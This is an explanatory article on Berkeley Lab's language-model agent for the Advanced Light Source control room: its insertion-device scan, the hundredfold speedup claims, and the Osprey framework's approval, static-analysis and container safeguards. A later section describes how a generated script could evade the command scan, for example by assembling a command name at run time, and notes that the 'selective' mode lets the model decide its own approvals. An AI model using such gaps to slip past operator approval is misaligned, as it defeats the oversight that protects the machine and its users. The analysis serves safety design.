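# Agentic AI experiments at Berkeley Lab's Advanced Light Source

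## The Advanced Light Source and what Berkeley Lab reported

The Advanced Light Source (ALS) is a synchrotron, a ring-shaped particle accelerator that produces X-rays, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (Berkeley Lab) in California. It is a US Department of Energy user facility, so the lab runs the machine and outside scientists use its light for research. In 2025 and 2026, researchers at the lab described two systems that let a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, operate parts of the facility. The Accelerator Assistant works in the control room, and its published demonstration is a measurement on the accelerator's electron beam. The other system prepares X-ray measurements at beamline 5.3.1, one of more than 40 experimental stations around the ring.

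### How a synchrotron makes X-rays

An electron gives off light when a magnet bends its path. If the electron is moving at nearly the speed of light, that light comes out in a narrow forward beam and reaches into the ultraviolet and X-ray range. A synchrotron keeps a beam of electrons circulating in a vacuum pipe, which at the ALS is about 200 metres around. The electrons radiate as magnets steer them through each bend. Radio-frequency (RF) cavities, metal chambers with a strong oscillating electric field inside, replace the energy the electrons lose on every lap.

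Bends are not the only source of light. The straight stretches between them hold insertion devices (IDs), each of which consists of two rows of magnets that face each other across an adjustable gap. The poles alternate along the row, so the electrons wiggle from side to side as they pass. In the type called an undulator, the light from successive wiggles adds up at one main wavelength, λ:

λ = (λᵤ / 2γ²) × (1 + K²/2)

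Here λᵤ is the length of one magnet period, γ is the electron's energy divided by its energy at rest, and K grows with the strength of the magnetic field. At an electron energy of 1.9 billion electronvolts, γ is about 3,700. With a magnet period of five centimetres, the first factor is about 1.8 nanometres, a wavelength in the soft (lower-energy) X-ray range. Moving the magnets closer together strengthens the field, which raises K and lengthens the wavelength, so scientists can tune the X-rays by changing the gap.

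The light leaves the ring along beamlines, which are chains of optics and instruments that select a wavelength, focus the light on a sample and record what the sample absorbs, emits or scatters. Most of the people who work there are visitors studying something like a battery material, a protein or a magnetic film. If they put the wrong sample in place or choose a poor exposure time, they lose some of their measuring time.

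Operators in the control room keep the electron beam stable for all users at once, and the accelerator physicists who work with them study and improve the ring. Their work overlaps with that of the beamlines at the insertion devices. Changing a device's gap alters the X-rays at one beamline. Hellert, Bertwistle and colleagues (2025) point out that it also strongly affects the optics of the whole machine in *Agentic AI for Multi-Stage Physics Experiments at a Large-Scale User Facility*, the paper that introduced the Accelerator Assistant.

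About 1,600 researchers use the ALS each year, by Berkeley Lab's count, and they come from almost all 50 US states and from universities, companies and other national laboratories. They apply for time months in advance, so proposals for January to June 2027 were due on 2 September 2026. Their experiments share one electron beam, and Hellert and colleagues write that an interruption can last several hours and immediately affects dozens of experiments. A wrong magnet setting or a mistuned RF parameter can cause an interruption and, in a bad case, damage hardware. An error in the control room therefore does much more harm than most errors at a single beamline, which explains why the lab's researchers put so much weight on limits and approvals when they gave a language model access to the machine.

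### Signals, setpoints and agents

Control room staff read and adjust the hardware through the Experimental Physics and Industrial Control System (EPICS), software that many accelerators and telescopes use. Each named signal in EPICS is called a process variable (PV), and the ALS has more than 230,000 of them. A magnet's power supply, for instance, may have one PV for the current it should deliver, called the setpoint, and another for the current it measures. Operators often notice a fault because the measured current lags behind the setpoint or disagrees with it. Reading PVs doesn't change the machine, but changing a setpoint moves a magnet or alters a current. Permission to change setpoints is called write access.

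Ready-made screens and programs cover routine work. When a new kind of fault appears, or physicists want a measurement they rarely make, someone has to work out which of the 230,000 names matter, fetch their past values from an archive and write a script to analyse them or to step the hardware through a sequence. Specialists in magnets, vacuum, RF systems and beam diagnostics each know their own part of the machine, so one person seldom knows enough to do this alone. If the beam is down, the beamlines sit idle while they work.

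Berkeley Lab's researchers want language models to take over much of that preparation. A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next, which lets it turn a request in ordinary English into an explanation, a list of steps or computer code. By itself it produces only text. It becomes an agent when other software lets it plan a multi-step task and call tools to carry it out. Such systems are called agentic AI. In a control room, the tools might look up a PV, query the archive or run a script.

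In a small example from Hellert and colleagues, a user of the Accelerator Assistant types "Monitor the beam current and RF cavity temperature". The agent finds the matching process variables (PVs) and writes a file that opens in the control room's usual plotting program, with past values loaded and new ones arriving live. The operator doesn't have to look up the PV names, and the next person can use the same file. This task changes no setpoints, but the lab's larger claim concerns tasks that do.

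### What the lab claims

In a news item titled *Agentic AI Enables Advanced Light Source Experiments*, Berkeley Lab describes the Accelerator Assistant as the first system based on large language models that can autonomously run multi-stage physics experiments at a production synchrotron. The lab says that jobs that used to require expert knowledge and hours of scripting now take minutes, and that in typical uses the time to prepare an analysis fell by a factor of about 100.

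The claim to be first depends on its qualifications. "Production" means that the ring serves paying or scheduled users, unlike a test machine, where a lost beam affects only the people who built it. "Multi-stage" means that the agent linked several kinds of work, from finding signals and retrieving old data to writing code, moving hardware and plotting the result. The restriction to language models matters too, because accelerator laboratories had long automated parts of their work with other methods. Berkeley Lab (2026) worded the claim differently in the introduction to a newsletter from its accelerator division, calling the Assistant the first AI system capable of such experiments at the ALS. That version omits the restriction to language models and limits the comparison to one facility.

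The hundredfold figure has also become less precise as it has been repeated. Hellert and colleagues apply it to preparing one representative task, not to the measurement that followed. The news item extends it to "typical machine-physics use cases". Berkeley Lab's *AI for Smarter, More Powerful, More Efficient Particle Accelerators* (2026), an article about a project to bring similar tools to other US accelerators, describes an experiment set up "100 times faster than humans alone". A reader could easily take that to mean a hundred times as many experiments in a day, which the paper does not support.

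The word "autonomously" also needs qualifying. A person chose the question, and the agent planned and carried out the sequence from a single written request. The ALS had configured the agent so that an operator had to approve any write access to the control system before the hardware moved.

In these experiments, the agent studied the accelerator itself. The word "experiments" could easily mislead, because the facility exists to serve visiting scientists, who use its X-rays to study samples such as crystals and catalysts. The lab refers to accelerator physicists and machine-physics uses, and in the published demonstration the agent changed the gaps of insertion devices and recorded how the vertical size of the electron beam responded. The task was still technically difficult, since a mistake could have stopped work at every beamline. But the result is evidence about running and diagnosing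 a ring, and it doesn't show whether an agent can run a good experiment on a material.

### The order of events

Lead author Thorsten Hellert and colleagues submitted their preprint on 21 September 2025, and *Physical Review Research* published the paper in 2026 (volume 8, article L012017). On 21 and 22 January 2026 the lab held a workshop on agentic AI for user facilities, which Hellert organised with colleagues from the ALS and other parts of the lab. The article about other US accelerators followed on 2 February.

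The news item is undated, but it was published in February 2026. Berkeley Lab's *Director's Corner* lists it in the accelerator division's first newsletter of the year, and the introduction to that newsletter refers to the January workshop as having taken place "last month". The item was probably posted between 9 and 16 February. It appears on a Berkeley Lab web page that seems to run from newest to oldest, between a post about a magnet for the Large Hadron Collider, dated 9 February, and a notice about the workshop, dated 16 February. This estimate assumes that the page is in strict order.

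The paper on beamline 5.3.1 came more than six months later. The journal received the manuscript on 22 June 2026, accepted it on 30 July and published it online on 1 September. The paper describes a different system, with a different purpose, from the one in the February news item. Dating the news item to September confuses the two systems and wrongly suggests that the control-room agent has just begun to run X-ray experiments for users.

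### A light source without light

The Advanced Light Source (ALS) had no beam when the beamline paper appeared. The facility had scheduled a shutdown from early July 2026 through the end of the year to replace the electrical switch station that supplies all power to the accelerator. The old station had reached the end of its working life. The ALS expects to have beam again in late January 2027.

AI was therefore not running either kind of experiment at the ALS in autumn 2026. Visiting scientists had no X-rays for their samples, and accelerator physicists had no electron beam to measure. An agent could still have searched old data or drafted a script, because neither task needs a running machine. The lab's published results came from earlier operation. The dates show this for the beamline paper, since the journal had the manuscript about two weeks before the shutdown began.

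The ALS will run only briefly and intermittently in 2027 because the lab is preparing to rebuild it. Berkeley Lab says the project, called ALS-U, will increase the brightness of the soft X-ray beams at least a hundredfold. The first of two new accelerators, an accumulator ring, is mostly in place, and engineers plan to bring it into service in spring 2027. Users will have no beam for a month during that work, and for about six weeks afterward the ALS will shut down roughly four days a week. Users can expect at least three more months of beam in the second half of the year.

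The second accelerator is a new storage ring, where electrons circulate while they produce light. Workers must remove the present ring to make room for it. The facility calls this shutdown "dark time" and plans to start it no earlier than October 2027. In a letter to users, the Advanced Light Source said the dark time would last approximately 22 months. Its online timeline gives the same figure in one place and at least two years in another. Even if the dark time lasts only 22 months, it would not end before about August 2029. Beamlines would then return one by one, and the facility warns that full operation may take another year or more.

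This leaves little time to test the Accelerator Assistant further on the ring where Hellert and colleagues made their measurement. Any such test has to fit between late January 2027 and the start of dark time. The ALS will keep setting aside shifts for accelerator physics in 2027, which suit the kind of study the agent has performed, but commissioning of the accumulator ring will compete for the same weeks. After dark time, the lab will have to learn to run a new storage ring, with magnets and a beam that behave differently from those in the published demonstration.

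## The insertion-device experiment

In the published demonstration of the Accelerator Assistant, an operator asked the agent to close and reopen the gap of each insertion device at the ALS while recording the vertical size of the electron beam. The plots would show whether the beam size depends only on the gap's width or also on whether the gap was closing or opening.

### Why moving a gap disturbs the beam

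An ideal insertion device would shake the electrons from side to side with pushes that cancel, so the electrons would leave exactly as they came in. Real magnet blocks differ slightly in strength and position, so some field is left over, and its strength changes with the gap. Part of this field acts like a quadrupole, a four-pole magnet used in accelerators to focus the beam. A quadrupole turned by 45 degrees, called a skew quadrupole, pushes an electron up or down depending on how far left or right it is, so some horizontal motion becomes vertical.

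The leak matters because the beam is very flat. Advanced Light Source's *machine information* gives its size in the straight sections as 251 micrometres across and about 8 micrometres high. (These are root-mean-square, or rms, values, a standard measure of spread.) If small effects are left out, the vertical size σ at any point follows from two quantities:

σ = √(β × ε)

Here β describes how strongly the ring's magnets focus the beam at that point, and ε is the vertical emittance, a measure of the beam's combined spread in position and angle. In the middle of a straight section, β is 1.72 metres and ε is 0.04 nanometre-radians, which gives a vertical beam size of 8.3 micrometres. The horizontal emittance is 50 times larger. If another one per cent of it leaked into the vertical direction, the vertical emittance would rise by half and the vertical beam size would grow to about 10 micrometres.

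Some visiting scientists can see such changes in their data. In scanning transmission X-ray microscopy, a small X-ray spot crosses the sample point by point, so a change in the beam partway through the scan leaves a stripe in the image. Leemann, Liu and colleagues (2019) showed such an image from ALS beamline 5.3.2.2 in *Demonstration of Machine Learning-Based Model-Independent Stabilization of Source Properties*. They also recorded the vertical beam size changing by more than 2 micrometres, or 4%, during an ordinary run as users around the ring adjusted their gaps.

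The ALS already corrects for most of this. For each insertion device, physicists measure how the beam responds at different settings and store the corrections in a table, which the control system uses to adjust other magnets as the gap moves. According to Leemann and colleagues, measuring a typical polarising undulator took a whole eight-hour shift. The lab repeated the measurements at most twice a year, and the ring drifted in between. In autumn 2023 the ALS added a neural network that uses the devices' settings to predict the remaining change and cancels it with skew quadrupoles. Hellert, Ford and colleagues (2024) reported in *Application of deep learning methods for beam size control during user operation* that over two months the network held the vertical beam size steady to 0.32 micrometres rms, close to the measurement noise of 0.3 micrometres.

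### What hysteresis would mean

A system shows hysteresis when its state depends on its past as well as on its present settings. In the usual example, an iron core magnetised by a strong current keeps some of its magnetism when the current falls, so the same current can correspond to two different fields. Slack in a mechanical drive can have a similar effect, because the true position then depends on the direction of approach. On a graph of beam size against gap, hysteresis would separate the closing and opening measurements, which would otherwise overlap, into a loop.

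A loop would be a practical problem for the corrections. A table holds one entry for each combination of settings, so if the beam had one size at a 30-millimetre gap while the gap was closing and another while it was opening, no single entry could be right for both. The same problem would affect the neural network, because its inputs are the devices' present settings. The software would have to track how each device had moved.

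In a 2024 paper, Hellert and colleagues had already reported a small loop elsewhere in the system. When they stepped the skew quadrupoles used for the correction up and down, the vertical beam size differed between the two directions by 0.15 micrometres on average. They neglected the difference because it was half the measurement noise, but noted that better instruments or larger corrections could make it matter. The agent's experiment tested for the same behaviour in the gaps of the insertion devices.

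### From the request to the plot

In a four-sentence request, the operator asked for the smallest and largest gap of every insertion device over the previous three days, and then for a script to move each device from its largest gap to its smallest and back while measuring the vertical beam size at beamline 3.1. The script was to divide the gap range into 30 points, wait 5 seconds at each for the device to settle, and then read the beam size five times at 5 Hz. The operator also asked for a hysteresis plot of beam size against gap.

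The request therefore contains most of the experiment's design. *Agentic AI at the Advanced Light Source* (Hellert, Montenegro and Sulc, 2025), a workshop paper about the same demonstration, describes the person who wrote the request as an expert operator. That person knew which quantity to measure, where to measure it and how long a device needs to settle. The agent had to supply the signal names, the old data, the working code and the order of the steps.

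Beamline 3.1 was a natural choice because the ALS uses it to monitor the electron beam. Mirrors focus X-rays from a bending magnet onto a material that turns them into visible light, and a camera records the spot. Berkeley Lab gives the beam's size there as about 48 micrometres rms in both directions. The beam is taller there than in the straight sections because the ring focuses it less tightly. Physicists can still use this one camera to learn about the rest of the ring. When Leemann and colleagues steadied the beam at beamline 3.1, the unwanted variation in the microscope images at beamline 5.3.2.2 fell by a factor of four.

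The agent first wrote a plan, and the operator approved it. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Multistage Physics Experiments at a Large-Scale User Facility*, the journal letter version of the paper by Hellert, Bertwistle and colleagues (2026), describes the steps that followed. A small language model, chosen for speed, turned "last three days" into a start and end time that the archive could use. Another part of the system matched "ID gap" and "beam size" to the right process variables. With the names and dates settled, fetching the old gap values took a single routine request to the archive.

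The agent then wrote and ran three Python scripts. The first found the minimum and maximum gap of each device in the archived values. The operator had already chosen the number of points, the waiting time and the number of readings, so the Advanced Light Source's documentation page *ALS Accelerator Assistant* overstates this step in describing it as finding "optimal measurement parameters".

Setting the ends of the scan from recent history has some advantages over using the full range of the hardware. The wiggler that feeds three beamlines in sector 5, for example, can operate at gaps from 12.5 to 180 millimetres, and users may need only part of that range in a given week. The scan also stays within positions that the devices have recently reached. This is a useful precaution, since the 2024 paper describes damaged insulation on a correction coil that caused electrical faults when one device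 was at certain extreme gaps. But if nobody had moved a device for three days, its minimum and maximum would be the same, and the script would have nothing to scan.

The second script moved the hardware, so it needed the operator's approval for write access. At each point, it set the gap, waited and took the five readings. It measured 30 points on the way in and 30 on the way out. The third script drew the graphs.

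Scans like this can go wrong in ways that are hard to foresee from a written request. To train their neural network, ALS physicists had earlier run a script that moved the insertion devices for 12 hours, mostly at night. The amplifiers that drive the gaps often tripped, which could leave a device stalled for several hours until an operator noticed. The physicists added pauses to the script to protect the amplifiers and audible alarms for known faults. Hellert and colleagues don't report whether the agent's script checked for stalled devices or whether any stalled.

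### How long the scan took

The settings allow a rough check on the paper's figures. Five readings at 5 Hz take about a second, so each gap setting takes about 6 seconds, including the wait. The 60 settings for each device therefore take about 6 minutes, excluding travel time.

Moving the gaps adds little time to the scan. Leemann and colleagues mention gaps moving at 4 millimetres a second during users' experiments. At that speed, an undulator with a gap range of 14 to 45 millimetres would need about a quarter of a second for each step. The move may fit inside the 5-second wait, because the operator asked for the wait to follow each new setpoint. If it doesn't, taking every device on the ALS's list through its full range and back would add about 6 minutes to the whole scan.

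The scan probably covered between nine and 12 devices. The letter mentions plots "across all devices" but doesn't give a number. Hellert and colleagues write that the measurement takes about an hour, which is enough for ten devices at 6 minutes each. The ALS lists 12, which would need 72 minutes without travel, though someone might still round that to an hour. Leemann and colleagues showed the gaps of ten devices in their 2019 data, but the ring's equipment has changed since then.

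The devices appear to have moved one after another, since the scan took an hour. If they had all moved together, it would have taken about 6 minutes, and nobody could have told which device had affected the beam.

### The hundredfold claim

Hellert and colleagues estimate that preparing this measurement by hand would typically take several hours of scripting and debugging. With the agent, preparation took a few minutes. They put the speedup at a factor of about 100, even for an expert on the system.

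The ratio of "several hours" to "a few minutes" can vary widely, so the table below shows four cases. The preparation times are illustrative, not measured, and each case includes one hour for the scan.

| Preparation by hand | Preparation with the agent | Gain in preparation | Whole job by hand | Whole job with the agent | Gain for the whole job |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 5 minutes | 36-fold | 4 hours | 65 minutes | 3.7-fold |
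| 4 hours | 3 minutes | 80-fold | 5 hours | 63 minutes | 4.8-fold |
| 5 hours | 3 minutes | 100-fold | 6 hours | 63 minutes | 5.7-fold |
| 8 hours | 5 minutes | 96-fold | 9 hours | 65 minutes | 8.3-fold |

Preparation could therefore be 100 times faster, though the same wording would also fit a factor of 40. The whole job speeds up far less because the agent can't shorten the scan: the devices still need 5 seconds to settle. If preparation by hand takes four hours, an agent that prepared everything instantly would make the whole job only five times faster. For this experiment, Berkeley Lab's statement that hours of work now take minutes is true only of the preparation.

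The lab might want to save experts' time as well as elapsed time. If an expert can start the scan and turn to other work, the saving in that person's time could be much closer to the preparation figure. The expert may not be able to ignore the scan entirely, though, because the amplifiers can trip and someone has to notice when a device stops. Faster preparation may not save any beam time, since physicists can write a script for a planned study before their shift begins. It helps most during a fault, when the beam is already off.

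The manual figure is also an estimate. The workshop paper says that an expert "would" need several hours to identify the signals, retrieve the data and write the scripts, but neither paper reports timing anyone doing so. Hellert and colleagues chose the task because, in their account, such procedures come up too rarely for ready-made programs to exist. However, the ALS physicists who trained the neural network already had a script that moved the insertion devices while the archive recorded beam size at beamline 3.1. Their scan had a different pattern and purpose, but an expert who could adapt that script might have needed much less than several hours.

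It isn't clear whether the agent's few minutes include the operator's review. An operator should read a script carefully before approving it to move every insertion device in the ring, and that could easily take longer than the agent took to write it. If the review added 10 minutes to 3 minutes of preparation, the 80-fold gain in the table would fall to about 18-fold.

Hellert has put the claim more narrowly than some of the publicity. In *AI Copilot Keeps Berkeley's X-Ray Particle Accelerator on Track*, an article by NVIDIA, which makes the control room's AI processor, Hellert says the paper's figure is two orders of magnitude "for such a prompt". That limits it to requests like this one, where an expert already knows what to measure and most of the work is finding signals and writing code.

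### The result

The scan showed no significant hysteresis. In the plots, the vertical beam size at a given gap looked the same whether the device was closing or opening. Hellert and colleagues had expected this. They show the graph for one device and describe the others as consistent with it.

The letter doesn't give the size of the smallest loop the scan could have detected. The 0.3-micrometre noise in the 2024 paper allows a rough estimate, if the five readings at each gap are independent. Their average would have an uncertainty of about 0.13 micrometres, and the difference between the closing and opening values about 0.19. A loop of 0.15 micrometres, like the one in the skew quadrupoles, would be hard to see at any single gap. Averaging the differences over all 30 gaps could reveal it, because the uncertainty would fall to about 0.03 micrometres. The real uncertainty may be larger, because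 the camera may not deliver a new measurement five times a second. The letter doesn't report an average over the gaps, so the result is best read as ruling out a loop large enough to see on the graph.

The papers on the agent also don't mention whether the neural network was correcting the beam during the scan. If it was, it would have removed much of the effect of each gap before the camera recorded it. The plots would then show the ring as users experience it, which is useful, but would show less about the insertion devices themselves. The request covered only the gaps, but half of the 12 devices on the ALS's list are polarising undulators, whose magnet rows can slide lengthwise as well as open and close.

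The workshop paper treats the absence of hysteresis as validating both the measurement and the agent's work. That is a weak test by itself, because the closing and opening values would also have matched if, for example, a device had stalled or the script had read an unrelated, steady signal. Recorded gap positions would rule out a stalled device. A better check would be to run a hand-written script on the same device and compare the data, or to have the agent scan the skew quadrupoles, where physicists already know a small loop exists.

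The experiment shows that the steps worked together. The agent started from one request, found signals, retrieved old data, wrote code that moved real hardware and produced graphs that accelerator physicists accepted. The experiment tested a familiar question rather than searching for new physics, which suits a first demonstration because experts can recognise a strange answer.

The letter, in its text of 16 January 2026, describes one run of one request, so it doesn't establish how reliably the agent can do this. It reports no repeated trials, success rate or count of failed attempts, and it cites no supplement that might contain them. One success in one attempt is weak statistical evidence. An agent that succeeded only one time in 20 would still have a 5% chance of passing such a test, and the chance of a published success rises if researchers try several tasks and publish the one that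 went well. Hellert and colleagues also don't name the language model that wrote the scan script, which makes it hard to judge how a newer model would compare.

The lab may be able to answer many of these questions from its own files. The Accelerator Assistant saves its code, results and logs after every run, and these should show which devices moved, how long each step took and whether the script had to retry anything. The letter links to the system's source code, but not to the files from this experiment.

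## How the Osprey software turns a request into an approved plan

The Accelerator Assistant runs on Osprey, an open-source framework that Berkeley Lab first called Alpha Berkeley. Osprey assembles the text that goes to the language model, checks the replies and connects the model to tools. For each request, the 2025 version, which ran the insertion-device experiment, always condensed the conversation into a task, then selected tools, wrote a plan and ran it. In 2026 the developers replaced much of that sequence but kept many of the safeguards around it.

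### From a conversation to a task

Operators could reach the Assistant from any control room station or remotely, through a command line or a chat page. They logged in under their own names, so the software could keep each person's conversations and saved notes separate.

A language model rewrote the conversation as a short task description that later steps could follow without the rest of the conversation. This was needed because users leave out context. An operator who has been discussing the beam current, for example, may type "now show me last week", which means little by itself. The framework could also add facts from documentation, accelerator databases or the user's saved notes. In the developers' example from Osprey's *Orchestrator-First Architecture*, "Find beam current PV addresses" becomes a task to find the EPICS addresses for monitoring beam current in the ALS storage ring, which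 the user had not named.

This step can also lose information. An operator might mention early in a conversation that one device must stay still. If the rewritten task omits that, the model that writes the plan may never receive the restriction. The framework could pass along the earlier conversation, but only if the software recognised that the task depended on it.

Osprey next chose its tools, which it calls capabilities. Each is self-contained and has a described purpose, such as fetching archived data. For each tool, Osprey asked a model to judge, yes or no, whether it was relevant to the task, and included a few examples written for that tool. Osprey kept only the relevant ones. Hellert and colleagues chose this method so that the planning prompt wouldn't grow every time a facility added a tool.

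Including an irrelevant tool only makes the prompt a little longer, but leaving out a necessary one can make the task impossible. Even if the model accepted each necessary tool 98% of the time, and its mistakes were independent, a task that needed six tools would get all six only 89% of the time. Hellert and colleagues argue that the method scales well to a large set of tools, but they don't report its error rate.

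### Writing the plan

After the tools were chosen, a single model call wrote the whole plan before any tool ran. According to Osprey's *Orchestrator Planning*, each step had a capability, an objective, an expected output, a criterion for success and a list of inputs. Every output had a name, and later steps listed the names of the outputs they needed. For the beam-current request, the first step stored the addresses as "beam_current_pvs", and the second used them to write the answer.

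Ordinary code then checked that every capability in the plan existed and that every input referred to something available. Language models sometimes invent tools, and if the plan included an invented tool, the framework sent the task back to tool selection with a note about the error. These checks catch plans that can't run, but they would pass a plan to fetch the wrong week's data.

Osprey's developers illustrate the process with a wind farm. The user writes that the farm has been underperforming and asks the agent to analyse the past two weeks, find the turbines that fall below industry standards and rank them by efficiency. Osprey selects six capabilities and writes a six-step plan.

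| Step | Work | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Turn "past two weeks" into dates | 26 July to 9 August 2025 |
| 2 | Fetch turbine data for those dates | 1,680 readings |
| 3 | Fetch weather data for those dates | 336 wind-speed measurements |
| 4 | Look up performance standards | 85% or more is excellent, 75% to 85% is good, and anything lower needs maintenance |
| 5 | Write and run Python code to compare the turbines | Turbines ranked by efficiency |
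| 6 | Combine the ranking with the standards | Maintenance report |

The plan included the weather even though the user hadn't mentioned it. This makes sense because a turbine that produces little power on a calm day may be working perfectly. The totals fit hourly data, since two weeks contain 336 hours and five turbines with one reading an hour would produce 1,680 readings.

The named outputs were most useful in step 5. The framework gave the code-writing model a definition of each stored result, so the model didn't have to guess details such as the exact name of the list of times in the turbine data. The developers argue that this removes a major source of errors. The framework could also thin out large datasets automatically to keep them manageable, although this might remove a brief spike.

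The turbine and weather data came from mock services, stand-ins that return data in the form a real service would use. The example therefore shows how the steps fit together, but not whether the ranking would help a maintenance crew, who would have to deal with broken sensors and turbines switched off on purpose.

### Running the plan

The software worked through the finished plan in order, without using the model to decide what to do next. It saved its progress at checkpoints, so it could stop for approval and resume later.

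If a model call timed out, the software tried again. It made up to four attempts at calls that wrote plans. It waited 2 seconds before the first retry and doubled the wait each time, so it would spend about 14 seconds waiting between attempts before it gave up. If a call produced an invalid plan, the software could go back and make a new one. It didn't simply repeat the call, because the same problem might recur.

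Software can safely retry a model call or an archive search, but a hardware command may have worked even though the reply was lost. In that case, repeating "close the gap by 1 millimetre" would move the magnets twice, although repeating "set the gap to 30 millimetres" would change nothing. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (Du, Yin and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois, recommends that software check what happened to the first command before sending another.

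### A fixed plan or one action at a time

Many agents work without a complete plan. In a pattern called ReAct, short for "reasoning and acting", the model chooses one action, receives the result and then chooses the next. Osprey's developers later offered ReAct as a second mode, and Osprey's *Orchestration Architecture* compares the two modes.

Plan-first orchestration needs one model call for planning, while ReAct needs one for every step. It also lets an operator read the whole sequence before anything runs, which is the larger benefit in a control room. In ReAct mode, an operator could approve each step but couldn't see the steps that would follow.

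The disadvantage is that a plan is "fixed once created", as the developers put it. This works well for a task whose steps are known, such as the scan of the insertion devices, but less well for fault-finding. Suppose the beam disappears and an operator asks why. A plan might fetch the last hour of vacuum, RF and magnet data. If one vacuum gauge shows a sudden rise, an experienced person would look at the valves near it. The plan has no such step, because the model wrote it before the data was fetched. A ReAct agent could check the valves next, but with a fixed plan the operator has to ask again or the agent has to make a new plan.

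The developers recommend ReAct for open-ended requests such as "investigate this issue". Hellert and colleagues present troubleshooting under time pressure as one of the main reasons for building the Assistant, yet a fixed plan suits that work least. They argue for plan-first orchestration because it is transparent and gives people a chance to intervene. They don't compare it with ReAct on the same tasks.

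The Assistant combined them. A ReAct-style agent with a short list of permitted tools searched for signal names within one step of the larger plan.

The plan for the insertion devices also left out some important details. The agent hadn't yet fetched the old gap values when the operator approved the plan, so it could include a step to find the smallest and largest gaps but couldn't give the numbers. The agent put those in the scan script, which it wrote later, and an operator who wanted to know how far the magnets would move had to read it there.

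### Writing and running code

The agent wrote its own Python code for analyses that no existing tool covered. Hellert and colleagues found that a single request for a finished script could produce fragile or overcomplicated code, so they divided the job into three model calls:

1. The model wrote a short plan of what the script should achieve.
2. It wrote a schema, a formal description of the results that the script should return. For the gap ranges, a schema might require a name and two numbers for each device.
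3. It wrote the minimum code needed to follow the plan and return those results.

A schema makes a missing number easy to spot, but not a wrong one in the right format. For the insertion devices, the framework went through this process three times, with separate instructions for data analysis, machine operation and plotting. Hellert and colleagues call this division essential to robust performance in the control room, but they don't report how often scripts worked with or without it.

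Before a script ran, another program scanned its text for risky commands, a technique called static analysis. Osprey's *Human Approval* describes a search for known ways of changing a setpoint, including the EPICS command "caput". This search should catch ordinary code, but it could miss a script that starts a second program to make the change or assembles a command's name while running.

As a further barrier, scripts ran in containers, isolated environments with limited access to the rest of the computer. Some containers could only read from the control system, and others could also write to it. Du and colleagues recommend enforcing the boundary in an EPICS gateway, a server that sits between the agent and the control system and passes on only permitted requests. A gateway can block a forbidden write whatever the script contains, and the agent can't remove the restriction by changing its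 own code.

After each run, the Assistant saved files that included a Jupyter notebook, which keeps code together with its output. Another physicist could use these files to see how the agent made a graph and to repeat the analysis. The saved code should give the same answer from the same old data, but a new scan would measure a different beam, and the model might write a different script for the same request. Berkeley Lab's description of the process as "full reproducibility" is therefore too strong for the experiment as a whole.

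### Who approves what

Users could turn on a mode in which the agent stopped for approval of its plan. The operator approved the plan for the insertion devices this way. Users could also review code before it ran and check changes to the agent's saved notes. Code that only read data could run without review, but the ALS always required an operator's approval for write access.

The ALS chose that rule, but the framework allowed others. In the documentation on human approval, the developers describe settings that require approval for all Python code, only for code that writes to the control system, or for none. They recommend turning approval off everywhere only during development. They also sketch a custom rule under which operators would need less approval during the day than at night.

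Current versions still let each site choose whether actions need human approval. According to Osprey's *Architecture Overview*, a site can set approval for each tool to "always", "selective" or "skip". Under "selective", the Claude language model determines whether a person has to approve the action. That is a weak safeguard for hardware, because a model that misinterprets a request may also be wrong about whether it needs a check. Osprey's developers advertise "mandatory human approval for every hardware write" on the project's front page, but this is true only if the site keeps approval switched on.

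### What "autonomous" means under this rule

Under the approval rule, the Assistant was autonomous only between approvals, when nobody had to steer it.

One approval could cover hundreds of changes to the machine. The scan used 60 gap settings for each device, so with about ten devices the script would have made some 600 changes. As Hellert and colleagues describe the system, the operator approved the script before it ran and didn't have to confirm each movement. So although an operator must approve all write access, a person doesn't necessarily look at every new setpoint.

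An agent that was autonomous in a stronger sense would choose its next measurement based on the results of the last one. If the beam size looked odd at one gap, for instance, it might take more readings there. The published experiment didn't require this because the operator had already specified the scan.

### What a reviewer can catch

The approval rule protects the machine only if the operator can judge what the agent proposes. Some mistakes are easy to see in a script, such as a gap limit far outside the normal range or a missing wait between movements. A careful reader might also check where the script leaves the magnets. The operator had asked for each device to move from its largest gap to its smallest and back, so a script that did exactly that would leave every device at its largest recent gap, even if it had started at a different one.

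Other mistakes depend on facts that aren't in the code. A signal name can look right but belong to a sensor that no longer works. The smallest gap in the archive may come from a fault rather than normal use. The script also doesn't show that the amplifiers driving the gaps often trip, or that a neural network may be correcting the beam size during the scan. An experienced accelerator physicist might think of these problems, but a newer operator might miss them and approve the script.

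Berkeley Lab presents the Assistant as a way to lower the barrier to work that now requires experts. But a user's approval is a weaker check on an experiment when the user has less expertise. People also tend to check less carefully once a system has been right many times. Hellert and colleagues didn't test how well operators review generated code. Researchers could test this by putting known errors into scripts and counting how many the operators find.

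Du and colleagues recommend treating an agent as a fallible operator and placing limits where its mistakes can't bypass them. For example, hardware or control software should enforce a motor's permitted range and speed. They don't consider an instruction in the model's prompt a safety boundary, because the model may misinterpret or misapply it.

### Local and outside models

The ALS could run language models on the control room's network or use commercial models hosted elsewhere. It ran the local models with a program called Ollama on a computer with an NVIDIA H100 processor. The Assistant reached the commercial models through CBorg, a gateway managed by Berkeley Lab that forwards requests to providers of models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

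A request to a local model stays inside the control network instead of crossing the internet. The model's size is limited by the processor's memory, which is 80 gigabytes in the standard H100. A model with 70 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, needs about 140 gigabytes if each parameter takes two bytes, so a single H100 could hold it only in compressed form. The best commercial models are usually better than local ones at writing code, but using them means sending signal names, operating data or draft scripts outside the control network.

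Different jobs can go to different models. The small model was enough to work out the dates for the scan, but a script that moves hardware may justify a stronger one. Hellert and colleagues explain this trade-off but don't compare the speed or accuracy of the local and outside models.

An outside service can also fail or limit the number of requests. Du and colleagues suggest a local model as a backup, provided the software tells the user about the switch or asks permission first. Otherwise, an operator who has come to trust one model's scripts might unknowingly approve a script from a weaker model.

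### The 2026 redesign

*Status of Osprey*, a May 2026 conference paper by Hellert, Martino and colleagues, reported that the team had replaced the in-house software that condensed tasks, selected capabilities and wrote plans with a general-purpose coding agent. Coding agents let a language model read files, run commands and call tools. Osprey currently uses Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic. The developers said they switched because such products improve within weeks and a small team at an accelerator can't keep up. They also cited a recommendation from a Department of Energy workshop, apparently the one Hellert helped organise in January, so the recommendation wasn't entirely independent.

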